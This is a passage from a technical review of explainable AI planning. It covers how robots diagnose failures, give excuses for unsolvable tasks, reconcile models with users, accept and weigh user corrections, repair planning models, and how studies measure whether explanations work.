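In the trials, Dora found the magazine in 11 of 21 searches. Causes of failure included flat batteries, slow planning and perception errors. The researchers tested the explanations on three searches that had failed because of perception errors, and on seven more in which they had hidden the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room. Hanheide and colleagues report that Dora explained nine of these ten failures, but their run-by-run results show only eight. In one of the other two runs, Dora had mistaken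 something else for the magazine, so it detected no failure to explain. In the other, the planner ran out of memory.

Dora explained six of the seven searches for the hidden magazine. The magazine was in a container each time, but only two of the top-ranked explanations placed it there. The others were that there was no magazine, that Dora could not reach part of the building, or both. In one run, Dora was unsure whether it had found a meeting room, and assigned a probability of 0.82 to the assumption that the room held no magazine. In another run, a person told Dora that it was in a meeting room, and the container became the most likely explanation.

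The opposite mistake also occurred in one of the earlier searches. The magazine was in an office that Dora had failed to enter, but Dora wrongly concluded that it was inside a container in the meeting room. The researchers call this explanation sensible, given Dora's knowledge about magazines.

Only two runs tested Dora's questions to a person. Dora asked all four questions in one run and stopped after two in the other. It also cannot plan a check that an object does not exist, so it could not have verified some of its own explanations.

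### Explaining surprises by hidden events

In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover noticed that it was moving less than expected. They could not fully observe the ground around it, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and made a new plan to free it. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) automates this kind of inference. Its model includes hidden facts, such as sand pits, and events that happen automatically whenever certain conditions hold.

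Suppose a rover at location L0 tries to drive east. The model predicts an event that moves it to L1, but the next observation shows it still at L0. The program now has a history that contradicts itself. It can repair the history in three ways:

- add an event that the rover did not observe
- remove a predicted event and identify a condition for it that did not hold
- change a hidden fact about the initial state

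In this case, the program removes the predicted move. That move requires that there be no pit at L0, so the program supposes that there is one. To account for the pit, it assumes that the pit was there from the start. It also checks that every event in the revised history has a cause and that the history includes every event that should have happened.

The search looks for the history with the fewest changes, which is not necessarily the most probable one. If several histories need equally few changes, the rover adopts the first one found. It then plans as if that history were true, but can revise it if later observations contradict it.

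This causes trouble when the true cause is not in the model. Suppose the rover has a broken axle, but the model has no proposition for axles. A sand pit still fits the observation, so the rover may use a lot of energy digging itself out of a pit that does not exist. If no known cause fits, the program discards the history and starts again from the latest observation. It assumes by default that all hidden facts are false, so it also loses any pits it had inferred earlier and may try the same move again. Starting again lets the rover continue but explains nothing to the user. Reporting that no cause in the model fits would be more useful, because this is evidence of a gap that the designers did not anticipate.

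Molineaux and colleagues compared this method with a version that replanned after surprises without looking for their causes. Explaining surprises raised the share of goals achieved from 65.3 to 78.7 percent on 25 randomly generated rover problems, and from 52.5 to 76.0 percent on 25 satellite problems. Both differences were statistically significant. The study did not measure how often the explanations were correct, and the model included all the hidden causes. The results therefore support using diagnosis to recover from known kinds of trouble, but the study did not test it on unknown kinds.

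### Excuses for having no plan

When no plan exists, a robot can say what would have to be different. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) defines an excuse as a change to the initial state that would make an unsolvable task solvable. For example, a household robot might say it could tidy the kitchen table if the kitchen door were unlocked. An excuse may add objects, but it may not change facts that directly contribute to the goal. Otherwise, the robot could say it would succeed if the table were already tidy.

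In their main example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads there, but it is locked and its key is in room 2. Door 2 leads to room 2, but it is also locked, and its key is in room 1. Any one of the following changes would solve the problem:

| Change | What the robot could then do |
|---|---|
| Door 1 is unlocked | Drive into room 1 |
| The robot has key 1 | Unlock door 1 and drive in |
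| Door 2 is unlocked | Fetch key 1 from room 2 and unlock door 1 |
| The robot has key 2 | Unlock door 2, fetch key 1 and unlock door 1 |

An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes, so the robot should not ask for both keys. The researchers also prefer excuses that address earlier obstacles. They consider "door 1 is unlocked" unsatisfactory because the robot could unlock that door itself if door 2 were open.

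Tracing an excuse further back can lead in a circle. If the robot had key 2, it could open door 2, and if door 2 were open, it could eventually reach key 2. The researchers count both excuses as good. Door 1 arguably belongs to the same circle, because key 2 is behind it. To choose between good excuses, a designer can give each change a cost. The excuse with the lowest cost is called perfect, although it is perfect only according to those costs.

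An excuse does not show whether the problem is in the world or in the model. Göbelbecker and colleagues developed the method partly because their household robot's vision system often failed to detect objects. If it misses a cup, the excuse may be that the task would be possible if there were a cup on the table. A user who can see the cup then learns that the robot has missed it. A missing action is harder to notice. If the robot can unlock doors but its model has no action for doing so, the excuse will still be that the door needs to be unlocked, because the method changes only the initial state. The user may then keep unlocking doors unnecessarily.

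### Finding what makes a task unsolvable

Much research on unsolvable tasks produces certificates, which prove that no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* argues that such proofs do not help people understand why. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) instead bases its explanations on waypoints that every plan would have to pass through.

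The conversational system from Fouilhé and colleagues also answers questions about unsolvable tasks. If the user asks why a task is unsolvable, it lists the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. If the user asks how to make the task solvable, it lists the smallest sets of goals to give up. Suppose a parent cannot fit in a sports match with either dinner or a shopping trip. The parent can resolve both conflicts by giving up either the match or both dinner and shopping, and has to decide which goals matter most.

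In *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, Welt, Lodemann and colleagues keep the goals unchanged and look for the smallest set of state variables whose removal makes the task solvable. Removing a variable works as it does in the lattice of simplified user models. The simplest approach is to try all sets in order of size. Their faster method uses minimum hitting sets, as the logical search for model reconciliation does, so each failed attempt narrows the choice of which set to try next.

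The researchers reported results for 388 unsolvable tasks. The new method solved 329, while trying all sets in order solved 50. However, solutions averaged between 6 and 15 variables, depending on the domain, which is too many for most users to take in. The researchers deliberately created tasks that needed large corrections, and they note that these tasks do not necessarily resemble real modeling mistakes.

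The smallest correction may not be unique either. In the example with the two keys, removing any one of four variables is enough, namely the variable for either lock or for either key's location. Welt and colleagues' method returns only one smallest set, so a user would not know that there were three others.

### Explanations the user can act on

An excuse describes a change that would help but not why the robot needs it. Model reconciliation gives the reason but not the remedy. Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, combines them. The method looks for a complete explanation E of the robot's plan, and a set of changes Z that would make the user's preferred plan optimal in both the user's corrected model and the planner's:

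C(π_user, M_user + E + Z) = C*(M_user + E + Z)

C(π_user, M_planner + Z) = C*(M_planner + Z)

Because the changes have to work in the user's corrected model too, the user can see why they would help.

In one example, a robot takes a long route instead of leaving through door B. The door is locked, and the corridor behind it is dark. The user knows the corridor is dark, but not that the door is locked or that the robot cannot open locked doors or drive in the dark. The locked door alone explains the detour. But to make the shorter route possible, someone would have to unlock the door and turn on the lights. If the robot asked for both changes and explained only the door, the user would not understand why it needed the lights. The combined explanation therefore has to add that the robot cannot drive in the dark, which is in neither the shortest explanation nor the shortest excuse.

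Such an explanation may not exist, because the changes available to the user may not be enough. Like any explanation by model reconciliation, it also depends on the planner's model being right.

In a study, 90 people watched videos of a robot arm that rearranged blocks in a seemingly inefficient way and then failed to do another task. Each person received only the reasons, only the changes, or both. The average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were:

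| Rating | Changes only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood how to get the desired behavior | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Found the answer clear | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Was satisfied with the answer | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Trusted the robot | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The combined explanation was significantly better than both alternatives on the first measure. It was also significantly clearer than the changes alone, but its advantage in clarity over the reasons alone was less certain (p = 0.057). Satisfaction, trust and workload did not differ significantly. Caglar suggests that people may find it harder to use a list of changes if they do not know the reasons for them. However, participants only rated whether they understood what to do. They did not have to change anything and see whether the robot then behaved as they wanted.

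### Using language models to choose between changes

A search program treats all changes that work as equally good unless someone assigns costs to them. If a robot vacuum cleaner cannot reach a room, for example, removing a wall from the model works just as well as removing a chair. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, tested whether language models could identify the more reasonable change. They took solvable tasks and deleted between one and four facts, so they knew that a reasonable repair existed. They then tried three approaches:

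- The language model proposed a change on its own.
- A search program found changes that worked, and the language model chose one.
- The language model ranked possible changes, and a search program used the ranking to find a combination that worked.

They also gave each method tasks in which it had to make a particular plan possible. The table shows GPT-4's results, summed from the figures for each domain because the paper's own totals for the second approach do not match those figures.

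| Approach | No plan exists (564 tasks): working changes | Of these, reasonable | A given plan fails (563 tasks): working changes | Of these, reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 399 | 136 | 493 | 264 |
| Search, then language model | 464 | 81 | 258 | 164 |
| Language model, then search | 270 | 56 | 375 | 278 |

When no plan existed, GPT-4 on its own found the most reasonable changes, but 165 of its 564 attempts did not produce a working change. A planner can detect these failures automatically, but it cannot detect when a working change makes no sense, which was true of most working changes for these tasks. Letting GPT-4 choose from the search results did not solve the problem, possibly because the search often stopped before finding a reasonable option.

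These rates are out of date. GPT-3.5 had found only 9 reasonable changes for the unsolvable tasks, compared with GPT-4's 136, and current models are far more capable than either. The more lasting limitation is that Caglar and colleagues asked which change to the environment would be most reasonable, not which fact the model has wrong. Moving a chair is easier than moving a wall, but that does not make it more likely that a chair is blocking the robot.

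### Several causes for the same failure

The probability a robot assigns to a diagnosis depends on which other causes are in its model. Suppose a rescue robot tries to drive through a doorway, but its recorded position does not change. It may have hit a ledge under the dust, a wheel may have jammed, or its position sensor may have frozen. Assume that only one of these can happen at a time and that each would always leave the recorded position unchanged. The probability of each cause after the failure is then its initial probability divided by the sum of the initial probabilities of all the causes in the model.

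| Cause | Probability before the attempt | After the failure | After the failure, if the model has no ledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ledge | 0.06 | 60% | not considered |
| Jammed wheel | 0.03 | 30% | 75% |
| Frozen sensor | 0.01 | 10% | 25% |

If the designers forgot about ledges, the probability the robot assigns to a jammed wheel rises to 75 percent without any additional evidence. The robot should therefore reserve some probability for causes that are not in its model. Dora's figures also need caution, because Dora multiplies the probabilities of the assumptions in an explanation but does not divide the result by the total for all the explanations that fit. A figure of 0.82 therefore does not mean that the diagnosis has an 82 percent chance of being correct.

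The rescue robot would be more accurate if it said, "I haven't moved. I may have hit a ledge, but a jammed wheel would look the same to me. Can you see the wheels turning?" Here the robot gives the most likely cause as a hypothesis, names the main alternative and asks for an observation that could distinguish them. It doesn't need to find out which is true if the next step, such as backing away from the doorway, would be the same either way. The cause matters more if the commander is about to send someone into the building to repair a wheel.

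Only one of the three causes listed for the rescue robot stopped it, but all four excuses in the example with the keys can be true together. The user can choose whichever change is easiest, provided the model is right. With either list, the user may know that every item is wrong, and the robot then needs a way to accept that correction.

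## Letting the user correct the planner

Suppose a rescue robot plans to reach a victim through the south corridor, which is 6 units long. The commander saw on a camera that the corridor has just collapsed, but the robot's model still has it open. The commander expects the robot to take the north route, which is 8 units long, and asks why it is heading south.

Model reconciliation assumes that the commander's belief is wrong. The two models differ in one fact, and the robot's plan works in the commander's model only after the correction "the south corridor is clear", so that correction becomes the explanation. It is complete, as short as possible, and consistent with the planner's model, as the definition requires, but it is false because rubble blocks the corridor. A commander who trusts the robot's sensors more than a blurry picture will withdraw the objection, and the robot will drive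 into the rubble.

The algorithm has run correctly. It requires every correction to agree with the planner's model, which normally stops the robot from deceiving the user but here excludes the truth. Conformant and conditional explanations have the same weakness, because they too change only the user's model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2018 paper on uncertain user models that a robot can explain only what it believes. They add that this belief can be wrong, in which case the robot and the user could refine it together.

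The commander can ignore the explanation. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) allows for a user who questions a plan, concludes that the planner's model is deficient and keeps their own plan. This avoids the rubble once, but the corridor is still open in the planner's model, so the next plan may go through it again.

### Rejecting part of an explanation

RADAR, a decision-support system, lets its users veto corrections. In an example from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a commander is planning the response to a fire, and RADAR suggests a plan with unexpected steps for alerting the fire chief. When the commander asks why, RADAR answers that deploying big engines and deploying rescuers both require an alert. The commander accepts this for rescuers but rejects it for engines. RADAR then changes its own model and makes a new plan that the commander doesn't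 need explained.

A short explanation also helps the user correct the planner. It lists the facts that the plan depends on and that the two sides seem to disagree about, so the user can check a few items instead of a whole planning model. But the list can miss a disagreement if the planner misjudges what the user believes. If the robot wrongly assumes that the commander also thinks the corridor is open, the corridor won't be on the list.

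In some settings the user's view is correct by definition. D3WA+, which the same book describes, helps experts write planning models for chatbots. If the model has no solution, or rules out a conversation the expert wanted, the tool shows a simplified version of the model that still has the fault, along with an example of a plan that fails. This explanation serves only to help the expert find the fault, and the expert then edits the model.

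Allowing the user to reply is not enough if the replies cannot include "that is false". In the dialogue system from *On Model Reconciliation*, the robot proposes corrections and the user has four possible responses:

- accept the plan
- point out that some of the corrections are redundant
- report the step at which the plan fails in their model
- offer a cheaper plan

If the robot proposes a fact that the user's model lacks, the procedure for the user's side simply adds it. The researchers assume that both sides are truthful, but this doesn't help the commander, because the robot is truthfully reporting its mistaken belief that the corridor is open.

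### Dialogues in which either side can object

Formal dialogues about plans often give the user more room to argue. In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021), for example, the user opens with a question and can raise objections for the planner to answer. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let both sides object. An argument in their system is a smallest consistent set of premises that proves a claim. A counterargument is one whose premises contradict those of the other argument. The protocol has four moves:

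| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | User | The system has used a premise that the user cannot derive and has not yet asked about |
| Support | System | The user has just made a query, and the system has a new argument to answer it |
| Refute | Either | They have a new counterargument to something the other side has argued |
| Understand | Either | They have no other move left |

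The user opens each dialogue with a query and ends it with the "understand" move. No dialogue can go on forever, because each side has a finite number of formulas and cannot repeat an argument.

In the rescue, the commander would first ask about the southern route. The robot would support its choice with two premises, that the corridor is clear and that it is the shortest way. The commander would refute the first by arguing that the ceiling has come down and that a fallen ceiling blocks a corridor. The robot could refute this in turn if it had a more recent scan. Otherwise it could only reply that it understands, and the dialogue would end because the commander would have nothing to add.

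The robot's model would still show the corridor as open, because only the user's knowledge base changes. After the dialogue, the user adds arguments from the system until the system's conclusion follows, and deletes any earlier beliefs that conflict with them. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds in this sense. In their worked example, the system cannot answer the user's last objection, and the update then deletes the rule that objection was based on.

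This makes sense because the protocol is meant to help the user understand a decision, even one they disagree with, and the user's knowledge base represents what the user thinks the system knows. But the commander would only learn why the robot was about to drive into the rubble, and the robot's plan would not be corrected. A designer could make the protocol more useful by adding a rule that whenever the system runs out of counterarguments, it marks the disputed premise as doubtful in its own model and plans again.

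Simulated dialogues usually brought the user's knowledge closer to the system's than a single explanation did. In the largest test, similarity increased by 67.6 percent with a dialogue and 37.8 percent with a single explanation, but the dialogue took 556 moves on average. Similarity also increases when the user agrees with the system on something false, so it would go up if the commander accepted the falsehood about the corridor.

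The researchers also recruited 100 people online, 97 of whom finished the study. Participants had to find out why a home robot called Roomie seemed to be offline. One group received a single explanation, while the other could choose from four follow-up questions.

| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
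| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

Both differences between the two main groups were statistically significant. However, the score of 0.30 is suspicious, because each question had four options and people who guessed at random would average 1. The single explanation probably left out much of what the questions covered or led people to wrong answers, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. People also chose how many questions to ask, so the higher scores of those who asked several may partly reflect greater interest. Because Roomie was right about its own faults, nobody in the study corrected a system that was wrong.

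### Reconciliation in both directions

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, do not assume that either the robot or the person is right. Each follows their own plan at the same time. Reconciliation begins when the person interrupts with a comment, or when the robot sees the person depart from the plan it predicted for them. A language model then looks for the facts that caused the mismatch.

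The robot's observations matter because a busy commander may not voice an objection. If the commander sends a rescuer around the north side without explaining why, the robot can notice that this route makes no sense when the south corridor is open, and ask about it.

Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how accurate each side's model becomes over repeated rounds, how closely the two models match, and what people think of the robot. Measuring accuracy and agreement separately is useful because the two models can match and both be wrong, as they are after the robot has persuaded the commander that the collapsed corridor is clear.

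The paper reports no results, and none seem to have appeared since. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also present the experiment only as a proposal. The experiment would leave out the hardest case, in which one side has a false belief to defend, because both sides would start with incomplete but correct information.

The framework depends on a language model's ability to infer from a conversation what each person believes. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) examines this ability with six dialogues from an existing collection of team conversations. It uses language models to track what a team collectively believes and to detect where those beliefs are wrong. As the title indicates, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz consider the models' understanding of other minds limited.

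### An assistive robot that accepts corrections

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, by Britt Besch and colleagues, describes a working system that users can correct. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. It offers actions such as grasping a cup, and the user steers the arm to carry them out. If the robot does not offer an action, the user can ask why.

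Besch and colleagues distinguish five kinds of mismatch that may lie behind such a question:

| Mismatch | Example | Can the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not know this kind of object | A toy pineapple is not in its database | No, an expert has to add it |
| The robot has not located the object | It knows about mugs but has not detected the purple one | Yes |
| The robot has never learned the action | It cannot cut apples | No, an expert has to add it |
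| A precondition of the action is not met | It cannot pour because it thinks it is not holding the thermos | Yes |
| There is no real mismatch | It can pick up the apple after all | Yes, if the object is in fact missing from its model |

A language model first picks out the action and the object in the user's question. The system then searches the robot's models in four steps:

1. It looks for the object in the database of known objects. If it finds no match, it reports that the object is unknown.
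2. It looks for the action among those that are possible right now. If it finds the action there, it tells the user that the robot can do it.
3. It looks for the object among those the robot has located. If the object is missing, it reports this.
4. It looks for the action among those that are blocked. If the action is there, it names the unmet precondition. If not, it reports that the robot has not learned the action.

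The language model does the matching at each step, so when the user asks about a "greenish cup", the system can recognize it as the object `mug_green`.

The user can accept the answer or dispute it. If the user insists that there is a green mug on the counter, a model that processes images and text looks for it in the camera image. If this model finds the mug, it suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view, so that the robot's own vision system can detect the mug. If it finds nothing, or if moving does not help, the robot adds the mug to its planning model anyway and asks the user to show where the mug is by steering the arm toward it.

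When the user objects that a precondition is unmet, for example by saying "But the microwave is open!", the system finds the corresponding proposition and overwrites it without checking whether the user is right. A robot that worked this way would handle the collapsed corridor correctly, since it would record the collapse as soon as the commander mentioned it. However, it would do the same if the commander were mistaken and the corridor had not collapsed.

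In a pilot with the real robot, the researchers asked the questions themselves, and the system answered all of them correctly. They then tested it on 40 recorded episodes with a digital copy of the robot, running each episode three times for a total of 120 conversations.

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot has not located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
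| Suggest how to move for a better view | 16 | 78.1% |

A language model given the images but not the robot's models did considerably worse on all three tasks. This is unsurprising, because a picture of a kitchen does not show how the robot's models represent it.

Most errors with preconditions came from odd names in the robot's database. It listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92.4 percent. The researchers wrote the dictionary after looking at the failures and tested it on the same episodes, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. The system used a fairly small language model that ran locally, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

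One of the researchers and a language model judged the answers. They agreed closely, but the same language model had produced the answers. More importantly, the simulated tests covered explanations and suggestions for moving the wheelchair, but not overwriting the robot's model. The only evidence that users can correct the robot is therefore one demonstration by its developers. Besch and colleagues did not run a user study, but they suggest one as future work.

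### From an objection to a lasting repair

Overwriting a fact works when the user can name the fact and it concerns the present situation. Often, though, the user knows only that a certain plan fails, and the error is in the planner's description of an action. This error will affect other plans until someone corrects it.

*A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati) defines model repair as changing a model until it satisfies a set of constraints. A constraint may be a plan that has to work or a plan that has to fail. A user's objection can supply either kind. "That won't work" identifies a plan that has to fail, and "we always do it this way" identifies one that has to work. Most of the surveyed methods only rearrange propositions already in the model, whereas domain concretization introduces new ones.

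A plan from the user also makes the computation easier. Deciding whether *k* changes are enough to make a given plan work is NP-complete, while making an unsolvable task solvable without such a plan is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally expect to be harder.

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, present a method that uses both kinds of plan and finds the smallest repair that satisfies them all:

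1. Run every example plan in the current model.
2. For each plan that works when it should fail, or fails when it should work, list the changes that could put this right.
3. Choose the smallest set of changes that deals with every listed problem.
4. Apply the changes and run all the plans again. If new problems appear, add them to the list and repeat.

The third step is a version of the hitting-set problem that also appears in logical methods for model reconciliation.

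In a constructed example, the Fetch robot's model lacks the fact that it has to tuck its arm before it drives. The robot picks up the block, starts to move and topples. The user provides that plan as one that has to fail at the second step, and provides "pick up, tuck, move, put down" as one that has to work. The model includes the propositions "arm tucked" and "crouched", and tucking makes both of them true. Some possible repairs are:

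| Change to the model | Does the good plan still work? | Does the bad plan now fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving needs a tucked arm | yes | yes |
| Moving needs a crouch | yes | yes |
| Moving needs an empty gripper | no | yes |
| Moving needs a block in the gripper | yes | no |

Two single-change repairs satisfy both constraints, one requiring a crouch before moving and the other a tucked arm, and nothing in the method favors either. If it chooses the crouch, the robot may crouch next time and drive with its arm out, which would topple it again. The repaired model would then have to make that plan fail too, leaving only the tucked arm. But this repair is still incomplete, because moving also requires a crouch. None of the three plans shows this, so a method that finds the smallest repair leaves it out.

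The user could prevent the second fall if the robot stated the repair before using it. Someone who knows the robot can immediately correct a statement like "I now assume that I have to crouch before I drive." Repairs and explanations by model reconciliation consist of the same kind of change to a planning model, so the robot could use the same templates for both.

Repair methods that change only actions are wrong for the collapsed corridor. If the commander gave the southern route as an example of a plan that must fail, such a method would look for a missing precondition of driving, and the robot might then avoid usable corridors elsewhere. The robot first has to find out whether the commander objects to this corridor or to driving in general, which it can usually do by asking one question.

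Users may also object to a whole pattern of behavior, such as the robot entering a room before someone has turned off the gas. No finite list of plans can express this objection. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, therefore let users describe desired and undesired plans in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or always. The complexity of repairing the model ranges from NP to PSPACE, depending on how much of the language users can use.

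### Choosing between repairs that fit

Lin and colleagues' method ignores names, which can hint at what is wrong with a model. Someone who reads "arm tucked" and "move" can guess why the Fetch robot topples, and a language model may be able to as well. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested this on 12 planning domains with randomly inserted errors. They measured how well the proposed changes matched the real errors, using the F1 score (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no overlap), and what share of the example plans behaved correctly after the repair.

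| Method | F1 score | Example plans that behave correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.49 | 100% |
| Language model with the highest F1 score (GLM 5.2, without the example plans) | 0.87 | 82% |
| Language model that satisfied the most plans (DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the example plans) | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were much better at finding the actual errors, but their repairs did not always satisfy the constraints. In one domain, the card game Thoughtful, only 6 percent of the plans behaved correctly with either model. A user might explain that a plan fails, receive a repair that looks sensible, and then see the planner propose the same plan again.

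With default settings, the best score rose from 0.53 for language models released in 2025 to 0.85 for those released in 2026. Apart from OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, the test covered only open-weight models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The scores may also be too high, because the planning domains are public and could have been in the models' training data. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining a language model that ranks the possible changes with a search program that guarantees the chosen repair satisfies every constraint.

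A robot can keep several candidate repairs instead of choosing one, and look for a plan that works across them, as in domain concretization. For the Fetch robot, tucking the arm works whether moving needs a tucked arm, a crouch or both, so the robot can drive safely before it knows which repair is right.

*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) measured the benefit of keeping several candidate corrections. The study simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that accept or reject certain settings according to hidden rules. The controller started with a wrong rule for each stage and a few observations that several corrected rules could explain. A language model proposed one correction for each rule and got 16 of the 48 exactly right. The controller could also give up on a task and use a backup, which always worked but was expensive.

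The table shows total costs over 1,536 tasks. In the isolated tasks, the controller started from scratch each time and ran no tests. In repeated work, it learned from each result, and in the last column it could also pay for up to four tests per device.

| How the controller weighted the corrections | Isolated tasks | Repeated work | Repeated work with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's proposal treated as certain | 9,227 | not tested | not tested |
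| Half the weight on the proposal, half spread over all that fit | 9,030 | 8,500 | 8,069 |
| Equal weight on all that fit | 9,264 | 7,960 | 7,978 |

On isolated tasks, keeping the alternatives reduced costs by 2.1 percent compared with relying on the proposal alone. Costs were lower on 8 devices, equal on 7 and higher on 9. In repeated work, equal weights did best, and adding tests did not improve the results. When the proposal had extra weight, the controller used the backup more often (741 times versus 571), so it had fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

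A test was worth running only if a possible result would change what the controller did next, and the same applies to asking the user a question.

### When the user is wrong

RADAR lets users override the planner, but Bercher and colleagues point out that the planner may have better information than the user about some parts of the task. They suggest that the two should then discuss which of them is correct. A robot that accepts every correction may replace correct information in its model with the user's mistakes. For example, if the user wrongly insists that the microwave is open, the assistive robot may push a mug into a closed door.

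A robot can instead treat a correction as evidence. Suppose that before the commander speaks, the rescue robot gives the south corridor a 5 percent chance of being blocked. Suppose also that the commander reports 90 percent of real collapses, and mistakenly reports one in 2 percent of cases where the corridor is clear. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a blockage after a report is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70.

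If the camera picture is so poor that mistaken reports occur in 10 percent of cases, the probability is only about 0.32.

The right response also depends on the cost of each mistake. The south corridor costs 6 if it is clear. Suppose it costs 14 if the robot has to turn back, and that the robot can check the corridor from a junction for an extra cost of 1. The expected costs, with the lowest in bold, are:

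| Probability of a blockage | Go south | Go north | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no report) | **6.4** | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 32% (report from a poor picture) | 8.6 | 8.0 | **7.6** |
| 70% (report from a clear picture) | 11.6 | **8.0** | 8.4 |

If the robot cannot check for a blockage, it should go north whenever the probability of one exceeds 25 percent. It should therefore follow the commander's correction even if it thinks the commander is probably wrong, because an unnecessary detour does little harm. But if the commander insists that a floor is safe when the robot's sensors suggest it is weak, the robot should ask for better evidence before giving up a precaution, because it could be lost if the commander is wrong.

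Asking the user "How do you know?" often helps more than asking "Are you sure?". A commander who saw the ceiling fall a minute ago has better evidence than an hour-old map, but one relying on the old floor plan does not. The commander can give this evidence within the dialogue protocol, because a counterargument includes its premises, which the robot can check separately.

Some corrections concern what the user wants, which the planner cannot learn from sensors. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes RADAR-X, an extension of RADAR that lets users name actions they want in the plan. If no plan can include them all, the system explains why. It can then offer a plan with as many of them as possible, or list the actions that conflict and let the user choose which to give up. The user still relies on the planner to determine which plans are possible, and a planner with a faulty model may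 get that wrong.

Whatever the robot decides, it should record a correction alongside its old information rather than overwrite it. The record could include who made the correction, when, and on what evidence. The robot could then undo the change if the commander turned out to have been looking at the wrong camera. If another team member asked why it was avoiding the south corridor, it could answer that the commander had reported a collapse there and that it had not yet checked the report.

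## Testing whether an explanation worked

A user who accepts a plan after hearing an explanation may have understood it or may have deferred to the planner. Researchers therefore look for signs of success besides acceptance. There are at least six, and an explanation can do well on some and badly on others.

### Six measures that can disagree

Take the commander who believes the robot's mistaken statement that the collapsed south corridor is clear.

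| Measure | How a study could test it | Result for this commander |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask why the robot is going south | Correct answer |
| Prediction | Ask which way it will go next time | Correct answer |
| Detection | Ask whether the plan will work | Wrong answer |
| Action | See whether the team reaches the victim | Failure |
| Trust | Ask for a rating, or count how often the commander follows the robot | High |
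| Satisfaction | Ask for a rating | High |

This explanation would look successful in a study that didn't measure detection and action, even though it led to the robot entering the rubble. If the commander had spotted the error and overruled the robot, trust and satisfaction would probably have fallen.

*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring trust with both a questionnaire and people's behavior, such as how often they follow the robot. In the corridor example, trust would be high on both measures, so neither would reveal the problem. A 70-person study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) is more useful because it tests whether explanations help people identify the cause of an agent's failure separately from their effects on satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

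### People explaining plans to a teammate

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies of model reconciliation in their search-and-rescue setting. In the first, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and marked the changes they thought would convince the teammate that the plan worked and was the best one. Each participant explained 12 plans.

Twelve people received only these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Few people in either group gave plan patches, which cover only the actions in the plan.

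The researchers expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, and they consider this hypothesis refuted. They suggest that the full lists were too short to be a burden, and nobody was under time pressure. The study therefore supports minimal explanations mainly when communication takes a lot of time or effort. It does not show whether minimal or full explanations work better, because no teammate received them.

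Participants generally agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their plans, but were less sure that these changes were sufficient. Some added written comments that compared the costs of routes or argued against one alternative. Others left out facts that a teammate could infer from watching the robot succeed. The agreement that map changes were necessary is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had shown everyone how to mark changes on a map before the task.

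### People judging the robot's plans

The second study was the 27-person game that also compared explicable and balanced plans. Players judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They lost 20 points for a wrong answer but no points for skipping a map. They received $10 and could earn up to $10 more for a high score.

On six of the 12 maps, the robot always followed its optimal plan. Players who asked for an explanation of an optimal plan randomly received one of three kinds: a list of every difference, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. The researchers then checked whether players drew the conclusion that the explanation supported.

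Players who asked for explanations were right in a large majority of cases with all three kinds of explanation, although Chakraborti and colleagues give the exact rates only in a graph. Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and more than half strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game.

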